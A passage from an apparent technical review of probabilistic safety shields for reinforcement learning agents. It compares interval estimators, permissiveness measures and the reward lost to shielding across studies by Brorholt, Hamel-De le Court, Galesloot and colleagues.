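Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon h from 6 to 200 in five environments. In one, where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 47% of runs with h = 6, 21.5% with h = 25, 4.0% with h = 100 and 1.5% with h = 200. In another, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With h of 75 or less, it took the dangerous road and 40% of runs were unsafe. No runs were unsafe once h reached 100. In the other three environments, h made little difference to safety. A short horizon is therefore a poor substitute for narrow intervals unless the designer knows that any danger from an action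 always appears quickly.

### Measuring what the shield leaves open

The simplest measure of permissiveness is the number of state-action pairs that pass the test. On the grid, two of the six pairs pass with Hoeffding's inequality and 1,000 attempts, and five pass with exact probabilities, so the loss of permissiveness is three pairs. The loss is counted from five pairs, not six, because the move right from B1 fails the test even with exact probabilities.

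In a real application, the exact probabilities are unknown, but the designer can bound the number of safe actions the shield blocks. The algorithm that computes the worst-case risk can also compute the best case, using the safest probabilities the intervals allow. Software such as *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) offers both. If the intervals are correct, the true risk lies between the two. A pair whose best-case risk exceeds θ is truly unsafe, so blocking it rules out no safe action. A pair whose best case is below θ and whose worst case is above it is undecided, and only more data can settle it. On the grid, all four blocked moves are undecided, including the one that is really too dangerous, so the number of undecided moves is an upper limit on the number of safe moves blocked.

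Counting pairs gives the same weight to states the agent visits constantly and states it never visits. Heck and colleagues therefore report the share of the agent's choices that the shield leaves unchanged. On the small drone model, the shield that allows only the safest actions left 21% of choices unchanged for the reward-seeking agent, 55% for an agent trained to be cautious and 72% for one that chose at random. Because this share depends on the agent as well as the shield, two shields can be compared on it only if they are tested with the same agent.

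*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) lets the designer assign each action a penalty, according to how much the action matters, which the controller incurs whenever it disallows that action. The penalties can be added up once over all states, or as the expected total during a run. If every action on the grid has a penalty of 1, the Hoeffding shield with its fallback has a total of 2, because it disallows moving right from B1 and up from B2, compared with 1 for exact probabilities. During a run, an agent that otherwise moves right reaches each of those cells only about 0.04 times on average, so its expected penalty is 0.08 compared with 0.04, and the difference hardly affects it.

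Dräger and colleagues then look for the lowest-penalty controller that meets the safety requirement however the agent chooses among the allowed actions. This condition is stronger than the threshold test, which guarantees only that a safe continuation exists. Finding such a controller is NP-hard, and they use mixed-integer programming, which yields better and better controllers until the user stops it. They also show that a controller that picks its set of allowed actions at random can be strictly more permissive than any that does not.

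The fallback rate is how often the agent is in a state where no action passes. A shield that often uses its fallback may leave many actions open, but in those states none of them meets the threshold θ. Brorholt and colleagues recorded this rate during training. Before the first rebuild, which came after 1,000 episodes, the pessimistic shields used the fallback most of the time. After one or two rebuilds, they mostly passed actions by the threshold test in every environment except the aircraft one. The estimator with a statistical guarantee, which combines Hoeffding's inequality with equal shares, was an exception because it sometimes remained too imprecise. The optimistic shields, which use the best case, rarely used the fallback even at the start, because almost every action passed before there was any data.

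The most basic measure of a shield with a violation budget is whether it exists. It does if the worst-case risk from the starting state is at most the tolerated risk. On the grid, with a slip frequency of 0.04 and Hoeffding's inequality, meeting this condition takes about 385 attempts per pair, whereas the threshold shield needs 142,000 before it allows all five safe moves. The existence of a shield is therefore a poor measure of the agent's freedom under it.

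## How much reward the blocked actions cost

An agent loses reward when its shield blocks an action that is both safe and useful. Some loss would remain even if the designer knew every transition probability, because any safety requirement rules out some dangerous behaviour that earns high reward. The intervals cause only the loss beyond that.

### An upper limit on the loss

For their shield with a violation budget, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare the best policy that obeys the shield with the best policy that is safe in the true environment. If the worst-case risks are computed exactly, the loss is at most the fraction

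ηH / (κ + ηH)

of the distance between the best and the worst possible total reward. As before, η is the error of the model, H the expected number of steps until the run has failed or is safe for good, and κ the margin by which the safest policy stays below the tolerated risk in the worst case. For a pair with two successors, the error is the distance from the true slip probability to the far end of its interval.

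The proof shows where the formula comes from:

1. Take the best policy that is safe in the true environment. If nature replaces the true probabilities with others from the intervals, the agent lands in a different state than it otherwise would with probability at most η per step.
2. Over a run of H steps on average, such a difference occurs with probability at most ηH. The proof counts every difference as a failure, so the policy exceeds the tolerated risk by at most ηH.
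3. To repair this, the agent tosses a biased coin before each run. With probability r it follows the safest policy for the whole run, and otherwise it follows the original one. The average risk meets the requirement if (1 − r)·ηH = r·κ, which gives r = ηH/(κ + ηH).
4. The shield permits a policy equivalent to this mixture. The agent therefore loses reward in at most a fraction r of its runs, and the proof assumes that it loses as much as possible in each of them.

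With η = 0.01, H = 50 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, which is close to no guarantee. With η = 0.0002 it falls to 0.09. In the running case, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 50,000 attempts per pair for an error of 0.01 and about 124 million for an error of 0.0002. A margin of 0.1 is impossible at θ = 0.05, because risk cannot be negative and the safest policy can therefore be at most 0.05 below the tolerated risk. With that largest possible margin, the limit is 0.91 for η = 0.01 and 0.17 for η = 0.0002.

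The limit on lost reward is loose even in tiny environments. On the slippery grid, with 1,000 attempts per pair and Hoeffding's inequality, η is 0.070, H is about 2.4 and κ is 0.024, so the limit is 0.88. But an agent whose preferred policy is to move right all the way loses no reward, because its worst-case risk of 0.034 is within the budget of 0.05. The proof allows for risk to rise by 0.17 from exact probabilities to the worst case, whereas this agent's risk rises by 0.03. Clopper-Pearson intervals lower the limit to 0.63, and the true loss is still zero.

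The formula also needs a value for H, which a designer who doesn't know the probabilities cannot compute exactly. The general worst-case value from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is already enormous for 15 states, so it isn't useful here. One of their test environments is a grid of 225 cells in which each unintended move has probability 0.025. The general value for that grid exceeds 10³⁶² steps, so the limit on the loss is indistinguishable from 1.

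A second version of the theorem avoids H by discounting later rewards with a factor γ. It replaces the fraction above with the smallest value, over all numbers of steps T, of

γ^T + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ).

Here the agent follows the original policy for T steps and then switches to the safest one. The term γ^T is the reward it may lose by switching, and Δ is the largest gap in any state between the worst-case risk and the true lowest risk. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.90 for η = 0.01 and 0.22 for η = 0.0002. The remaining difficulty is Δ, which can be large wherever there are loops. On the icy ledge, Hoeffding's inequality gave a worst-case risk of 1 when the true risk was 0.02, and a gap that large is enough by itself to push the limit above 0.9.

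The theorem therefore establishes that the loss disappears as the data grow, without predicting its size for any realistic amount of data.

### What the intervals add to the price of safety

The clearest measurement comes from Brorholt and colleagues, who rebuild the shield while the agent learns. They trained agents in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states, using 21 configurations and repeating each 100 times. They also trained one agent without a shield and one with a shield computed from the true probabilities. All shields allowed a risk of 0.05 over the next 100 steps.

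Besides point estimates, they tested two kinds of interval. One uses Hoeffding's inequality with equal shares of δ = 0.1. The other, called LUI for linearly updating intervals, shrinks faster and has no statistical guarantee. In the environment with the gravity well, the final policies performed as follows:

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
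| LUI intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The exact shield lowers reward by 10.5 points here compared with no shield, which is the loss due to safety itself. Using LUI intervals lowers reward by another 11.6 points at almost the same measured risk. With Hoeffding intervals, reward is 22.4 points lower than with the exact shield, which makes the total negative. This suggests that the agent received the small penalty for each step and collected few of the rewards near the well.

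The results differ in crossroads, the environment with the two roads. Without a shield, the agent takes the dangerous road, earns 9.57 and ends in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. Under the LUI shield, it takes the safe road, earns 5.12 and is never unsafe. Knowing the exact probabilities would not recover the missing 4.45 points, because a road with a 40% risk would still fail the test at θ = 0.05. Someone who compared a shielded agent only with an unshielded one would wrongly attribute this loss to the intervals.

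Wider intervals do not always reduce reward. In the antlion environment, where the agent has to walk around a predator, the wider Hoeffding intervals gave a reward of 6.33 with 2.8% of episodes unsafe, while LUI gave 5.27 with 4.5% unsafe. In the aircraft environment, Hoeffding intervals gave 15.54 and LUI gave 14.89, with a little over 8% of episodes unsafe in both cases. A shield also changes what the agent explores and learns, and in these two environments that effect outweighed the difference in width.

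The agent can also lose reward during training. When Brorholt and colleagues first rebuilt the shield, after 1,000 episodes, reward dropped temporarily in three of the five environments. Because the initial shield had relied almost entirely on its fallback, the rebuild changed the list of allowed actions so much that the agent in effect faced a new environment and had to adapt its policy.

### How the loss shrinks with more data

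Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead varied the number of samples when they compared interval-based shields with frequency-based ones. They built Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 0.95, computed the shield once and then trained the agent under it, with both known and unknown graphs. They also included a shield based on the exact probabilities.

With the smallest samples in slippery Pacman, no shield existed. When a shield did exist, the agent started with a low reward and stayed well within the safety requirement. It left permitted risk unused, which shows that the shield was too cautious. As the samples increased, the reward approached that of the exact shield. The paper plots these results without a table of values, so they are better evidence of a trend than of the amount of reward lost.

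Most of the safety requirements are also mild. Four of the six test cases allow a failure in up to half of all runs. The other two are stricter. Ordinary Pacman allows a 5% risk of being caught, and in a variant of the gridworld, an agent that touches a bomb must, with probability 0.99, reach a medic cell within ten steps and stay in one for another step.

The evaluation has too few episodes to confirm requirements this strict. Even if none of the 45 episodes per configuration fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 6.4%, above both 5% and 1%. A policy with a failure probability of 3%, three times what the gridworld variant allows, would complete 45 episodes without a failure about a quarter of the time. The evidence that these shields are safe comes from the proof, and the experiment mainly shows that there were no obvious problems.

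Some of the lost reward may come from how the agent divides its violation budget among the possible next states. Under the theorem, the shield permits a good policy, but the agent still has to announce the right budgets to follow that policy. The implementation uses a simple rule that gives each next state a budget equal to its own worst-case risk plus an extra margin. The margin is the same for every next state and as large as the current budget allows.

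On the slippery grid, suppose the agent starts in A1 with a budget of 0.05 and moves right. With exact probabilities, the rule gives every next state a margin of 0.047. B1 then has a budget of 0.090, which is enough to move right from there at a risk of 0.078. With Hoeffding intervals from 1,000 attempts, the margin shrinks to 0.024. B1 then has a budget of 0.158, but moving right from there has a worst-case risk of 0.209, so the agent is allowed to choose it only about a third of the time. A better split could give B1 up to 0.355 and allow the move every time, so this rule restricts the agent more than the wide intervals require.

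### When a shield raises the reward

A shield can also increase reward, because an agent with little data makes mistakes that the shield prevents. Galesloot and colleagues found this in safe policy improvement, where the agent learns from a dataset that an existing policy, the baseline, has collected. They tested SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever the dataset contains too few examples of a state-action pair, and DUIPI, which subtracts a penalty from the value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The shielded versions remove blocked actions from both the agent's choices and the baseline, and spread the baseline's probability for those actions evenly over the ones that remain.

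The shields used Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 divided equally over the transitions. The tolerated risk was 0.2 in three environments and 0.01 in Pacman. Each experiment ran 1,000 times, and the paper reports the average reward and the average of the ten worst runs.

With small datasets, the shielded versions earned more reward in all four environments, and the advantage was usually larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, at every dataset size, the worst runs with a shield were better than the average run without one. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well, so at these thresholds the shields did not visibly prevent near-optimal behaviour.

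In Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, the shielded agent with little data earned a reward just above zero. It avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded agent also failed to reach the goal, and it fell into holes. The shield did block useful actions, but this loss was hidden because the unshielded agent did worse.

These comparisons do not show how much reward the agent loses because the shield uses intervals instead of exact probabilities. The experiments include no shield built from exact probabilities, and unsafe states carry a negative reward, so preventing accidents raises the score directly. The shield is also given the graph and the unsafe states, which are enough to identify actions that cannot lead to danger, even without data. The unshielded algorithms do not necessarily use this information, so part of the improvement probably comes from it.

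It is also unclear how often the threshold determined which actions were blocked. In Pacman, two ghosts move at random, so a state-action pair can have up to 16 successors. With about 118,000 states and four actions, that makes up to 7.5 million intervals. Hoeffding's width then drops below the threshold of 0.01 only after about 94,000 attempts per pair, far more than a dataset of ordinary length can provide for most of the maze. In such states the shield has to rely on its fallback, which the guarantee does not cover, and the paper does not report how often this happened. For the river environment, it lists a fallback margin of 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, and the larger margin would block very little.

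More data can even reduce the reward of a shielded baseline. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that suited small datasets and kept them for large ones. As the intervals narrow, more actions pass the fixed threshold, and a baseline that chooses partly at random then takes some of the riskier ones. Wide intervals block more actions, which can accidentally help an agent that cannot judge actions itself.

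### What shields without a guarantee gain

Intervals that shrink faster than statistics allows leave the agent more freedom. LUI intervals do this by mixing the data with a prior interval, which counts as 5 to 10 imaginary attempts. Suppose the prior runs from 0 to 1, and the agent slips 40 times in 1,000 attempts. As long as the data don't contradict the prior, the interval runs from

40/1,010 = 0.0396 to (40 + 10)/1,010 = 0.0495.

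Hoeffding's interval at the running share ends at 0.110 and the Clopper-Pearson interval at 0.070. With θ = 0.05, only the LUI shield would allow an action that leads into the pit on every slip.

Using LUI intervals means losing the guarantee. Their length shrinks like 1/n, but the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, so more data makes them less reliable. With a true slip probability of 0.04 and 1,000 attempts, the interval misses the true value in more than half of all datasets. In about 6% of all datasets its upper end is too low, which is the dangerous direction. If all thousand state-action pairs in the running case had this slip probability, about 60 upper ends would be too low at once.

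A shield can also treat a point estimate as exact. In the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the frequency-based shields that violated the safety requirement often earned high rewards, especially in Pacman. But when Brorholt and colleagues used a point estimate in the antlion environment, the agent hardly left the area around its starting position, while the agents with interval-based shields found narrow paths to the goal.

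A likely reason is smoothing. The point estimate adds nine imaginary observations to each possible successor, so an untried move with two successors starts with a slip probability of 0.5. On the slippery grid without any data, moving right from B2 has an estimated risk of 0.5 and moving up has 0.625, so the fallback allows only the move right. With intervals and no data, every move has the same worst-case risk of 1, so the fallback allows them all. The cautious shield therefore starts out more permissive.

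Optimistic shields block an action only once there is enough data to conclude that it is too dangerous. This encourages exploration, but the agent has accidents while collecting the data. Suppose an action leads into the pit with probability 0.08, so a shield with θ = 0.05 should block it. With Hoeffding's inequality, the lower end of the interval rises above 0.05 after about 5,500 attempts and 440 falls. With the KL interval, it takes about 1,200 attempts and 100 falls. A tighter inequality therefore makes an optimistic shield safer and a cautious shield less restrictive.

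### Why the cautious shield was not always the safer one

In the aircraft environment, the shields were supposed to enforce a 5% limit on risk, but both cautious shields produced final policies that were unsafe in more than 8% of episodes. A less cautious shield's final policy was unsafe in 5.2% of episodes.

This does not contradict the guarantee, because the aircraft shields mostly used the fallback, which does not use θ. Under the fallback, a familiar route can look safer than a harmless but unfamiliar one. The optimistic shield assigns low risks to unfamiliar actions, so the agent tries them and sometimes finds a safer route.

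Under a cautious shield, the agent found new routes mainly through its unshielded random exploration. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted this exploration to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new after the shield had found one acceptable route. In the antlion and gravity environments, this kept it from finding better routes. In the others, the first route was often good enough.

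The time between rebuilds affected reward as strongly as the type of interval did. With LUI intervals, the average rewards were:

| Episodes between rebuilds | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 | 78.71 | −2.32 |
| 500 | −10.46 | 84.78 | 2.95 |
| 1,000 | 5.27 | 57.05 | 8.27 |
| 2,000 | 6.06 | 57.93 | 12.92 |

Frequent rebuilding hurt the agent in the antlion and gravity environments but helped it in sinkholes, where it looks for several distant goals among holes. The share of unsafe episodes rose with the reward in the gravity environment, from 0% to 8.2%, but fell in the antlion environment, from 9.7% to 4.0%. Early shields affect which data the agent collects, and those data shape the later shields, so small changes at the start can lead to very different policies. This made results vary most in the sinkholes and gravity environments, where the goals are far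 apart and the agent's first discoveries matter.

A short horizon let the agent take more risk and could also raise its reward. In the gravity environment, the agent with the LUI shield earned 24.61 with a 6-step horizon, and 47% of its episodes were unsafe. With a 200-step horizon, it earned 1.24, and 1.5% of its episodes were unsafe. A shield's reward is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's rate of unsafe episodes.

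### Intervals around smoothed estimates

The Hoeffding intervals in two of the three studies have a flaw of their own. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency k/n. Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues instead centre the interval on a smoothed estimate,

(k + w − 1) / (n + m(w − 1)),

where m is the number of successors and w the weight of the prior. This pulls every estimate towards 1/m. Neither paper widens the interval to make up for the shift, so the inequality no longer proves the stated guarantee.

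With two successors, the slack in Hoeffding's inequality usually covers the error. Brorholt and colleagues use w = 10 for their point estimates. In the running case, that weight turns 40 slips in 1,000 attempts into an estimate of 0.048 instead of 0.040. The interval extends 0.070 on each side of the estimate, and its probability of missing a true value of 0.04 remains far below its 0.0001 share of the failure probability.

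With more successors the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose a pair has five successors, the usual one has probability 0.7, and the agent has tried the action 200 times. A model with 1,000 such pairs has 5,000 transitions, so each interval may miss with probability at most 0.00002, and Hoeffding's width is 0.170. If w is 10, the interval misses the true value of 0.7 whenever the usual successor occurs 120 times or fewer, since (120 + 9)/245 + 0.170 is just below 0.7. The probability of this is 0.0016, about 80 times the permitted value. If all thousand pairs were like this one, the chance of at least one miss would be about 80% instead of the permitted 10%. Centring the interval on the observed frequency would have kept the probability of a miss below one in a million for each pair.

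The practical harm is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The interval excludes the probability of the usual outcome by a small margin, so every distribution within it gives the unusual outcomes slightly too much probability. This makes the shield too strict if the unusual outcomes are dangerous, and slightly too lenient if they save the agent.

Galesloot and colleagues also used smaller weights in three of their four environments. In their randomly generated environments, with four successors, w = 5 and 100 attempts, the interval for a true probability of 0.7 misses that value with probability 0.00005, which is below its 0.000125 share of the failure probability. The published results may therefore change little, but the proofs as written do not cover the intervals the programs computed. A designer can fix this with no loss by centring the interval on k/n, or can keep the smoothed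 estimate and widen the interval by its distance from k/n.

Both studies also assume that the intervals remain valid when the pairs' sample sizes depend on where the agent went.

### The effect of the inequality and the shares alone

None of the three studies varies only the inequality or only the division of δ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues always use Clopper-Pearson. Galesloot and colleagues always use Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, and mention that other methods may give tighter intervals. Switching from Hoeffding to LUI intervals both changes the width and gives up the guarantee. Comparing rewards across the studies would not help, because their environments, learning algorithms and shields all differ.

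The comparison between a known and an unknown graph comes closest to measuring the effect of K alone, since the unknown graph raises K. In the gridworld with 225 cells and five actions, K rises from at most 5,625 to about 253,000, which requires about 30% more samples for the same width. But the unknown graph also requires enough data to rule out absent transitions, so the comparison includes that effect too.

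A small calculation can indicate the size of the effect. Suppose an agent faces four shortcuts, each worth one point more than the detour around it. The agent falls into the pit if it slips on a shortcut, and the slip probabilities are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so all four are safe at θ = 0.05. The agent has tried each shortcut 1,000 times. The table gives the expected extra reward, ignoring any reward lost in accidents, and the probability that the same shield would wrongly allow a fifth shortcut with a slip probability of 0.055.

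| Shield | Expected extra reward, out of 4 | Probability of allowing the unsafe shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 4.0 | 0 |
| LUI intervals | 3.5 | 2% |
| Clopper-Pearson, share 0.009 | 2.8 | 0.04% |
| Clopper-Pearson, share 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0001% |
| Hoeffding, share 0.0001 | 0 | practically 0 |

With equal shares, changing only the inequality takes the shield from blocking every shortcut to recovering half of the possible reward. Giving the four shortcuts the larger share, as in the earlier split of 0.09 among ten important pairs, recovers another fifth. Neither change uses more data or weakens the overall guarantee.

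The ranking depends on how much data the agent has. With 100 attempts per shortcut, none of the three shields with a guarantee allows any shortcut, because the upper end of the interval stays above 0.05 even if the agent never slips. With several hundred thousand attempts, all three allow all four shortcuts. The choice of inequality and shares therefore affects reward only between these amounts of data, and only if some shortcuts lie on routes the agent would otherwise take.
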